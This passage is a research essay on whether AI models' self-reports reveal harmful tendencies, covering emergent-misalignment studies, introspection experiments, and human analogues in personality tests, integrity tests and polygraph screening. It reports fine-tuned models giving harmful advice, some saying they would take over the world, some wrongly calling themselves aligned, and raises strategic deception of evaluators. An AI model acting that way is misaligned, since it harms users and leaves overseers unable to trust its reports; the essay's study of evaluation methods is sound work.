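The trivia models may also have called themselves harmful because they had learned to answer questions wrongly. For an assistant that started out harmless, the wrong answer to "harmless or harmful?" is "harmful". Training on correct answers would reverse that habit whether or not the model had stopped giving dangerous advice. This can't be the full explanation, because the insecure-code models also rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did.

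All three measures come from the model's short written replies to prompts. Mostly fixed rules scored the answers about intentions, while a judge scored harmfulness, so the 0.90 correlation is not merely the result of using the same judge for both. But choosing to accept harm in a hypothetical case is very similar to giving harmful advice, and a model that tends to choose the nastier reply will score high on both. This overlap probably makes the 0.90 correlation higher than it would be if the criterion were an action, such as sabotaging a task. The 0.89 correlation is between two kinds of answer about the model and involves no measured behaviour. The 0.79 correlation is the closest of the three to a test of self-report.

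### When the behaviour changes and the description doesn't

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice wrongly chose the aligned description every time. When given ten attempts at each test question, these models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

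Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was clearly harmful. The insecure-code, security and legal models did score as somewhat more misaligned than the original Qwen on a self-assessment averaged over four kinds of question (0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.04). This partial change had not appeared when the models chose between two descriptions.

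One explanation is that training strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity, in every emergently misaligned model it examined. A model playing a malicious character would give harmful advice and call itself malicious without any introspection. But this doesn't explain why the security and legal models, which were among the most harmful, kept describing themselves as aligned. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening the ones that shape self-description. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, the directions associated with behaviour and self-assessment were nearly independent.

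### Comparing models and comparing situations

Even if every misaligned model had described itself correctly, this would be consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's findings, because the two studies tested different things. Vaugrante and colleagues asked whether more harmful models give worse accounts of themselves, while Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a single model can tell in which situations it misbehaves more. A model can do well on the first test and fail the second, as in this invented example. The first number in each pair is the percentage of the model's answers that are harmful, and the second is the percentage it reports.

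| Model | Medical advice | Investment advice | Legal advice | Jokes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 8 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| B | 65 / 45 | 35 / 45 | 55 / 35 | 45 / 35 | 50 / 40 |
| C | 80 / 65 | 100 / 75 | 70 / 75 | 90 / 65 | 85 / 70 |

The correlation is above 0.99 across the three averages but exactly zero across the four situations within each model. Model B's answers describe it as harmful fairly often, but they don't indicate that it does worst on medical advice.

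A model's rate of harm in a situation is m + d, where m is the model's average across situations and d is that situation's deviation from it. Averaging over situations removes d, so a comparison of models' averages depends only on m. Within one model m is constant, so the correlation depends only on d. Pooling all twelve pairs in the table combines differences in m and d and gives a correlation of 0.95, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the models can report which situations they misbehave in.

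Weckauff and colleagues came close to running both tests on the same models. They asked each model which description fitted it and had it predict how harmful its answer to each question would be. All the models, including those that correctly called themselves misaligned, guessed too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones. Predictions that depended little on the individual question would produce this pattern. Showing the models their own answers helped only modestly.

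A developer who wants to know whether a round of training has damaged a model has to compare models, which is harder when they are more alike. The 15 models ranged in harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.80, and a few clearly harmful and clearly harmless models can make a correlation much stronger. Among the six realigned models, which are closer together in harmfulness, the published scores for harmfulness and harmful intentions have a rank correlation of about 0.54. Six models are too few for a precise figure, and all 15 are variants of just three originals.

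### Noticing an internal state

None of these experiments shows whether a model draws on its internal state when it describes itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this by changing that state directly. Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it read a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference back while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not get the answer from the text. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

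Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, it tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model's account depended on its internal state, and that tampering with that state can make a model say it intended a word it never chose.

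Training affects what models will report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that open models become able to detect injections after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training only to imitate good replies. When they removed the internal direction behind refusals from Google's Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts suppresses some accurate reports. If so, a model that seems ignorant in an interview may sometimes be reluctant to answer because of its training.

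The models may just be noticing that something is odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the model's activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, the models still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

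*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can report a change in its own workings without having broad access to them. The researchers disturbed the open model OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The finished base model got 89.6% right. Early in training, when the model's answers were still at chance, a probe got 98.3% right. Even before the model had any training, the probe scored 37.2%, well above the one in nine expected by chance. These probe results show that the disturbance leaves an obvious trace.

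*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they choose their outputs. But it also finds that success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another, as it would need to for an evaluator asking about dangerous behaviour.

An injected thought is present in the model's activity while it answers. But Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a tendency to cave in on 40% of history questions exists only in how the model's weights respond to many different prompts, so no single pass through the network contains that rate. Similarly, people can tell that they are hungry but not how many snacks they ate last year.

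This may also explain why some trained tendencies show up in self-reports. If training shifts the model's activity in much the same way in every conversation, as the steering-vector results suggest, the shift is also present during the interview and can affect the answer. A tendency that appears only under particular conditions, such as a threat of replacement halfway through a task, would not affect the answer in this way when the evaluator only describes those conditions.

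### Models with no reason to hide

The misaligned GPT-4.1 models described their harmful tendencies openly. When asked what they would do with no one controlling them, some of the trivia models said they would take over the world. Nothing in the models' training rewarded them for hiding harmful tendencies, and the questions did not threaten them with retraining or shutdown if they admitted to any. The high correlations therefore show that a harmful tendency can appear in a model's description of itself when the model has no incentive to hide it. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport even a tendency it could detect.

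The Qwen models trained on security and legal advice called themselves aligned without any apparent motive to lie, so a reassuring answer can be wrong even when the model gains nothing by giving it. None of these experiments varied what a model stood to lose by admitting a harmful tendency, so they can't show how many of the admissions the models would still have made with something at stake.

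## Do personality and integrity tests work when people want to pass them?

Job applicants who admit to carelessness or theft may not get the job. Psychologists have studied for decades how much this distorts applicants' answers to personality and integrity tests, and whether the answers still predict conduct at work. Applicants do make themselves look better, and their answers still predict conduct, but only weakly. How well a test appears to predict misconduct depends heavily on who reports the misconduct.

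### Why the right answer is easy to guess

A self-report personality test is a list of statements such as "Pay attention to details" and "Shirk my duties". The applicant rates how well each statement describes them, often from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Each statement is assigned to a trait, and the applicant's score for a trait is the average of their ratings for its statements. Scorers reverse the ratings of statements that count against the trait, so a 5 for "Shirk my duties" counts as a 1 toward conscientiousness.

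*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how obvious the desirable answers to such statements are. Two language models rated how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 to 9. In a separate check, the same models' ratings of single trait words closely matched people's (a correlation of 0.95). "Pay attention to details" scored 8.17 and "Shirk my duties" scored 1.03. A job applicant can easily tell which of these an employer would prefer to hear.

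### How much applicants inflate their scores

Researchers usually express faking as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores within a group). *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies comparing job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45) and emotional stability (0.44), but only slightly higher on extraversion (0.11) and openness (0.13). If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67% of non-applicants. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mostly inflate the traits they think the job requires.

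Applicants and non-applicants are different people, though, so part of the gap in their scores could reflect real differences in personality. Hu and Connelly's *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (2021) avoids this problem by using 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once when little depended on it. The gap remained. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives Hu and Connelly's figures as 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. The gap was larger when people took the test as applicants first. Perhaps people who had first answered honestly remembered their answers and felt bound by them.

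Most applicants seem to exaggerate less than they could. Birkeland and colleagues found smaller differences between applicants and non-applicants than experimenters get when they tell volunteers to make the best possible impression. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, cites a survey in which 32% of respondents admitted to exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% to giving false answers. Both figures are probably too low, because they also rely on self-reports.

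### What faking does to prediction

Tett and Simonet (2021) explain in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* that people fake to varying degrees, so their scores come to reflect things like ambition as well as the trait the employer wanted to measure. Faking is a problem because of this variation. If every applicant added the same amount to their score, neither the ranking nor the correlation with later performance would change.

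Some psychologists think faking does no harm, or even helps. They argue that working out what an employer wants and presenting yourself accordingly is a social skill, one that theme-park workers, for example, need when dealing with badly behaved children. They also cite a study in which rejected applicants retook the same test six months later and barely raised their scores. But those people were applicants both times, so they may have faked both times. A better way to check this view is to compare how well scores predict job performance at high and low stakes.

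Personality tests predict performance only weakly when people want to pass them. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found average correlations with performance of 0.17 at low stakes and 0.13 at high stakes in unmatched studies. In matched studies, which allow a fairer comparison, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.12. At those correlations, someone who scores above the median has a 59% chance of being an above-median performer at low stakes and a 54% chance at high stakes.

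In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) compared 80 pairs of samples and found that scores from people with a motive to fake kept 64% to 72% of the predictive validity of honest scores. That is a smaller loss than in the matched comparison by Loy and colleagues, where such scores kept only 44%. In 55 of the pairs the motive was just an instruction to fake, but validity also fell in the 25 pairs with real applicants. In a critical review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) conclude that validity declines but useful prediction remains. That seems right for an employer with hundreds of vacancies, who gains from a small improvement in the odds, but the remaining validity is little help to someone who has to decide about one person.

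Faking can also change who gets hired while barely changing the correlation across all applicants. Suppose an employer will hire the top five of 100 applicants, whose honest scores would be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Everyone answers honestly except the five people whose honest scores would be 61 to 65, who each add 40 points and end up with 101 to 105. The actual scores still correlate with the honest ones at 0.96. If honest scores correlate with performance at 0.27, and faking itself has no bearing on performance, the actual scores correlate with performance at 0.27 × 0.96, or about 0.26. Yet all five people hired are fakers, and their average honest score is 63, compared with 98 for the five who would have been hired if everyone had answered honestly.

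An employer who used these scores only to reject the bottom five would have rejected the same people with or without the faking. ITB Academic Tests suggests that personality tests may be better for spotting very low scorers than for choosing among the best. But this works only if the worst candidates don't fake. If the five people with honest scores of 1 to 5 had each added 40 points, the correlation between actual and honest scores would still be 0.95, but the employer would have rejected five other people. Screening AI models for dangerous tendencies poses a similar problem, because the few most dangerous models may also have the most reason to hide those tendencies.

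Fakers are hard to catch. Some tests include statements that almost nobody can truthfully endorse, such as "I have never lied in my life." Correcting people's scores for their answers to these statements often fails to improve prediction and can make it worse. One reason, according to Hogrefe, is that people who really are conscientious and agreeable also tend to endorse them. Warning people against faking works somewhat better. ITB Academic Tests cites a meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations. But it notes that a warning may worry honest, self-critical candidates, and that it is false to claim that every faker will get caught.

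### Asking applicants whether they steal

Integrity tests focus on theft and other misconduct. In 1990, 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them, mostly to screen shop assistants and other less-skilled staff, according to *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Interest had grown after a 1988 federal law banned most private employers from using polygraphs.

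Overt integrity tests ask directly about dishonesty. OTA gives the example of asking whether taking small items home from work is stealing. QIC-WD's *Integrity Tests*, a guide from an American workforce centre, includes an item asking applicants for the dollar value of the supplies they take home each month beyond what the job requires. Personality-based integrity tests hide their purpose. They ask applicants how often they blush, whether they make their beds, or whether the statement that they love to take chances is true or false.

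OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, acknowledges that the right answer on an overt test can be obvious. A thief could then simply give that answer. Some items may avoid this problem by making dishonesty seem normal. One in the QIC-WD guide asks applicants whether they agree that everybody cheats and steals a little to get ahead. A person who believes this may not notice that agreeing counts against them.

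### Two meta-analyses that disagree

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) provides the most favourable evidence. It combined 665 correlations, based on more than 576,000 data points, and estimated that integrity test scores correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Its estimate for counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, rule-breaking and absenteeism, was 0.47, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's web page *Integrity Tests*. Both correlations are high for a questionnaire that applicants can fake.

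Much of the research on integrity tests came from the companies that sell them, and many of those studies were unpublished. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) therefore included only 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test. They found that test scores had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with counterproductive behaviour. For job performance, the average correlation was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

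All these figures include a correction for noise in the criterion. Two supervisors may rate the same employee differently, and such random error lowers the criterion's correlation with any test. To correct for it, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is not random error. If the reliability is 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.12 becomes 0.12/0.8, or 0.15. The correction estimates how well the test predicts real performance, but employers still have to make decisions with the test as it is.

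Ones and her co-authors objected to the new analysis, as did a separate group of critics. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards. Some kinds of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected correlations of up to 0.80 in studies involving polygraphs. Ones and her co-authors had themselves written, in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), the technical report behind their article, that agreement with a polygraph is not convincing evidence that a test works for selection.

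In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) tried to resolve the disagreement by focusing on the studies closest to real hiring. These studies tested applicants first, measured their behaviour later and did not rely on self-reports for the outcome. Sackett and Schmitt concluded that the excluded studies, the statistical corrections and chance were each unlikely to explain the disagreement. They could not find the cause because neither team had documented every correlation it used. The dispute remains unresolved, but the lower estimates seem the safer guide, given the gap between publishers' studies and everyone else's.

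### Answers that predict other answers

Van Iddekinge and colleagues separated the studies of misconduct by how researchers had measured it, and the result is the most useful in this literature for evaluators of AI models.

| Source of information about misconduct | Corrected correlation with the test | Chance that an above-median risk score goes with above-median misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own report | 0.42 | 64% |
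| The employer's records | 0.15 | 55% |
| Other people's reports | 0.11 | 54% |

One explanation is that the tests are good but the records are poor because employers never find out about most petty theft, which lowers the correlation between records and any test. Another explanation is that some people are more willing than others to admit to things. They admit to more on the test and again on a later survey about misconduct, so the two agree even if neither accurately measures how often they steal.

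The table alone can't decide between them. If misconduct and candour are unrelated, and nothing else links the test to the measure of misconduct, the correlation between them is

(test with misconduct × measure with misconduct) + (test with candour × measure with candour).

A good test and a poor one could both produce correlations very close to the published figures, as two invented examples show. In the first, candour plays no part, and real misconduct correlates at 0.6 with the test, 0.7 with later self-reports and only 0.25 with records. The test then correlates with self-reports at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and with records at 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. In the second, real misconduct correlates at only 0.2 with the test, but at 0.7 with both self-reports and records. Candour correlates at 0.6 with the test, 0.5 with self-reports and zero with records. The test then correlates with self-reports at (0.2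 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.44 and with records at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Ones and her co-authors had expected a gap of this kind in 1992, because not every thief gets caught. They also said they could not tell how much undetected theft lowered the correlations with records, or how much people's wish to look good distorted the self-reports. Both explanations are very likely partly true. The 0.42 does show that people's answers predict their own later answers. Using it as evidence about theft requires a measure of theft that doesn't depend on the thief admitting it or the employer noticing it.

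### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Since fakers are hard to catch, many test designers try to remove the obvious right answer. In a forced-choice test, the applicant must choose between statements that sound about equally good. For example, Okada and colleagues pair "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", which both scored 8.07 for desirability. An applicant could claim both on a rating scale, but in a forced-choice test, claiming more of one means claiming less of the other.

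Cao and Drasgow's influential 2019 meta-analysis put the average score inflation on forced-choice tests at just 0.06. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, show why that figure is probably too low. One study supplied more than 120,000 of the participants and so dominated the result. Its supposedly honest group took the personality test alongside tests used for real selection, and wasn't told it was only for research. That group probably faked too, which would make the difference between the groups small even if the test was easy to fake.

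Martínez and Salgado left out studies in which the honest condition was doubtful and analysed 82 samples. Some forced-choice designs resisted faking better than others. In an ipsative test, people rank all the statements in every group, so everyone's trait scores add up to the same total. Quasi-ipsative tests loosen this rule, so totals can differ and a gain on one trait need not mean a loss on another. Inflation of conscientiousness was 1.27 for ipsative tests and 0.49 for quasi-ipsative ones. These figures are corrected for measurement error, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found.

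Experiments that used both formats allow a more direct comparison, but their results conflict. Martínez and Salgado cite one in which faking raised scores by 0.96 on a rating scale and by only 0.26 under forced choice, and another in which faking affected both formats about equally. Forced choice usually reduces faking but doesn't eliminate it, because applicants can still guess which answer an employer prefers. For example, an applicant for an accounting job can guess that doing chores promptly matters more than making friends.

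The format also makes applicants harder to compare. Ipsative scores can show that a person is more conscientious than sociable, but not whether they are more conscientious than the next applicant, which is what an employer needs to know. Similarly, a person who steals every week and a person who has never stolen could both truthfully answer that they would sooner take stationery than cash. Quasi-ipsative tests and newer statistical methods recover some of the information needed to compare people.

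### Questionnaires for language models

Language models also describe themselves more favourably when a questionnaire looks like an assessment. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a 100-question personality test to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new conversation for every batch. A personality test is easier to recognise from 20 questions than from one.

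GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on the five-point scale when each prompt contained 20 questions instead of one, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, well over twice the largest shift that Birkeland and colleagues found in job applicants. With ten questions per prompt instead of one, shifts ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and larger and newer models tended to shift more.

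When Salecha and colleagues asked GPT-4 a single question and told it that the question came from a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as when they asked five questions together. This suggests that the effect of adding questions doesn't come only from the model keeping its answers consistent with one another. Some of the shift may come from a tendency to agree with any statement, since it shrank to 0.54 when they reworded every item to mean the opposite.

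Those models are long out of date. Okada and colleagues tested nine newer ones from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with assigned personalities, and answered either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On the rating scale, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. Under forced choice, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The forced-choice scores matched the assigned personalities somewhat less closely, perhaps partly because the models made 30 choices instead of giving 60 ratings. The results show that these models can fake when told to, and that matched pairs make faking harder. The study didn't test whether they fake unprompted, and playing a character reveals little about a model's own tendencies.

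An evaluator could build similar pairs out of dangerous behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar's results give this some support, because choosing the riskier of two situations predicted behaviour better than plain self-reports (0.22 against 0.04). But a forced choice between sabotage and blackmail would have the same limitation as the one between stationery and cash, because a model that would do neither still has to pick one.

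Job applicants' honest answers predict their performance to some extent, and faking can weaken that prediction. A more basic problem with models is that their answers may predict very little even without faking. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things AI assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers, so that nobody could blame a poor result on traits borrowed from human psychology. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

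The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and that figure was uncertain because there were so few models. Contreras estimates that noise in the ratings would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise can't explain the low average.

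Contreras also had three AI models judge the replies. On responsiveness, a broad measure of how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Integrity test scores likewise correlated most strongly with outcome measures that came from the same source as the answers. The AI judges and the models they judged had much the same kind of training, which may have given both the same standard for a good assistant. The evidence for the difference is a single statistical test across 25 models (p = 0.04), so it may not replicate.

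If it does, that matters for studies that use an AI judge to measure behaviour, as Vaugrante and colleagues did for harmfulness. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by recording what a model does, such as whether it deleted a file or sent a message. An employer's records miss most petty theft, but a log of a staged test can capture every action the model takes. Undetected misconduct is then a much less plausible explanation when the model's answers don't match the log.

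## Why is the polygraph poor at finding spies among employees?

The polygraph is poor at finding spies mainly because spies are rare. When nearly everyone tested is loyal, even a fairly accurate test will flag many more loyal employees than spies. The same arithmetic determines how much an evaluator learns when a model admits or denies a dangerous tendency.

### How the test works

A polygraph charts a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009). An examiner then infers from the charts whether the person lied.

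Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, describe the most common version of the polygraph test. The examiner usually asks three relevant questions about the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a particular file home yesterday, and three comparison questions, such as whether they have ever betrayed someone's trust. The examiner picks comparison questions that nearly everyone will answer with a lie, or at least with some doubt. A guilty person should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent person to the comparison questions.

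To score the test, the examiner compares the two sets of reactions. In a common system, the examiner gives each comparison a score from −3 to 3, which is negative when the relevant question produced the stronger reaction, and then adds up the scores. If a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive and 6 or higher as truthful, a total in between, such as −2, is inconclusive. Moving these cut-offs makes the test stricter or more lenient.

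A strong reaction to a polygraph question need not come from lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, points out that truthful people also fear being disbelieved, and that this fear affects the same measurements. An innocent engineer who could lose her career over a wrong result has good reason to react to a question about espionage. Higher stakes might therefore make liars easier to spot, or make truthful people look more like liars. The review found that neither theory nor the available data could settle which effect is larger.

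A guilty person can also try to beat the test by deliberately reacting more strongly to the comparison questions. Honts and colleagues accept that such tricks have worked in experiments, but the evidence about how often people use them in real tests is only anecdotal.

### Known events and unknown ones

After a theft, the examiner can ask about that theft, and both people know what would count as a truthful answer. In employee screening, the examiner has no specific event to ask about, and may instead ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. If she once told her husband a little too much about a bad day at work, she may not know whether "no" is a lie. This relevant question is also almost as vague as a comparison question, which probably makes reactions to the two harder to tell apart. And the examiner can't use the concealed information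 test, which looks for signs that a person recognises details of a crime, because there is no known crime.

Screening applicants adds a further problem, because the employer is trying to predict future conduct from a different kind of past conduct. Someone who lies about past drug use may be no more likely than others to become a spy.

In several studies, examiners who correctly identified a liar could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. The National Research Council warns that examiners may then focus the follow-up interrogation on the wrong question. A person hiding something serious could confess to a minor breach related to that question and satisfy the examiner.

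### How accurate the test is

The Council based its estimates on 57 studies, with 3,681 examinations. Every study concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime, although four used screening-type questions afterwards. The Council's accuracy index was the probability that a randomly chosen liar's charts look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. But results varied widely. At cut-offs that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the test caught 43% of liars in one study and all of them in another.

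These results are well above chance and much better than the accuracy of people who only watch and listen, which Honts and colleagues put at about 54%. But the Council thought both medians overstate accuracy in ordinary use. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and they lie about a clear-cut act they committed shortly before. Examiners in these studies also tend to be better trained and equipped than those elsewhere.

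Field studies have a different problem, because researchers often learn who was guilty from confessions. Suppose an examiner decided who failed by tossing a coin, then interrogated only those people. Some of the guilty ones would confess, but the guilty people who passed would never be identified. Researchers who studied only the people who confessed would find that all of them had failed the test, so the coin would appear to catch every liar.

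There is much less evidence on screening. In one Defense Department study, a test for espionage and sabotage caught about 85% of the liars and cleared about 78% of the truthful people. But when a truthful person failed, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation and have that person removed from the study, which made the test look better than it was. The only study of real screening covered 769 tests in which applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport answered questions about convictions, bankruptcy and marijuana. Its accuracy index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results the Council collected. The Council concluded that screening is almost certainly less accurate than testing about a known event, and not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on.

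### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the council expected of any real screening programme.

| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
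| Share of those who pass who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The strict test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but only about 1 in 200 of the people who fail it is a spy. With an index of 0.80, catching 8 spies would mean accusing about 3,600 loyal employees. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everybody loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The lenient test also misses 8 of the 10 spies.

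Real programmes seem to be lenient. The National Research Council cites 8,784 Defense Department examinations in which only 3% of people reacted significantly or disclosed something substantial. If nearly all of that 3% were innocent, a test this lenient would catch 48% of serious violators with an accuracy index of 0.90, and only 14% with an index of 0.70. Yet the Council found that officials widely believed passing the polygraph clears a person of suspicion.

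The table also leads directly to a general rule. Before the test, the odds that an employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Among those who fail the strict test, the odds are 8 to 1,598, or about 1 to 200. The 8 is the number of spies times the share of spies who fail (0.80), and the 1,598 is the number of loyal employees times the share of them who fail (0.16). So

8/1,598 = (10/9,990) × (0.80/0.16).

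Nothing here depends on the particular numbers, so for any test result

odds after the result = odds before it × (share of spies who get this result / share of loyal employees who get it).

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, and the fraction in the final brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Failing the strict test has a ratio of 5, and failing the lenient test has a ratio of 51. Passing has a ratio of 0.24 on the strict test and 0.80 on the lenient one.

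The rule explains why the same test can be useful to the police. If half of a group of suspects are guilty, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1. Failing the strict test raises them to 5 to 1, so about 83% of those who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% of the employees who fail.

### A dispute that matters little for screening

Psychologists still disagree about how accurate the test is when it is about a known event. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) argues that the research has hardly improved since 2003 and that the test's error rate remains unknown. It also accuses the test's supporters of misrepresenting the Council's report as evidence of 90% accuracy.

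Honts and colleagues replied with a meta-analysis of 138 datasets, 43% of which had appeared after the Council finished collecting studies. They found an average correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the test result, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91. They also found that the correlation was higher when the stakes were real (0.76) than when volunteers had nothing to gain or lose (0.61). This finding addresses critics' argument that laboratory results are weak evidence about tests where people's jobs or freedom are at risk.

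That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the studies with real stakes were field studies, and almost all of them relied on confessions to establish guilt. The problem with the coin-tossing examiner could therefore explain some of the increase. Among the laboratory experiments alone, offering volunteers an incentive made no statistically significant difference. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the sameness of the field studies is a weakness, but point to two studies that established guilt by testing people in pairs and found similar accuracy. The critics reject that method too. The argument was still going in October 2021, when Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) answered one of the polygraph's defenders in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*.

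Which side is right makes little difference for finding spies. Honts and colleagues' figure of 0.91, which leaves out broad pre-employment screening, is almost the same as the 0.90 the Council assumed in its table. An agency that accepted the defenders' figure would still have to investigate nearly 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught with the strict test.

### Why agencies keep using it

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. In October 2006, after the Council's report, the department stopped screening people without a specific cause. According to the Congressional Research Service, this cut the number of employees subject to testing from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500. The accepted causes include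 signs of an unreported relationship with a foreign power. People who show such signs are more likely to be spies than the average employee, so a failed test is stronger evidence against them. But the causes also include random selection, so the department did not end screening entirely.

The polygraph can be useful to an agency even if it is inaccurate. Security officials told the National Research Council that it was far better than background checks at revealing disqualifying conduct. The Council could not determine whether this was because the test detects deception or because people who believe in it admit things. It accepted that true admissions are valuable. But if people make them only because they believe the machine works, a machine that recorded nothing could draw out just as many. The Council found hardly any research on whether the test deters misconduct, but thought it probably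 deters some.

Admissions are harmful when innocent people make them. Honts and colleagues describe testimony from 2016 that the FBI treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. By one of their estimates, 83% of innocent people tested under that policy would be interrogated, which would put them at some risk of confessing falsely. Research they cite suggests that neither police nor polygraph examiners can tell false confessions from true ones.

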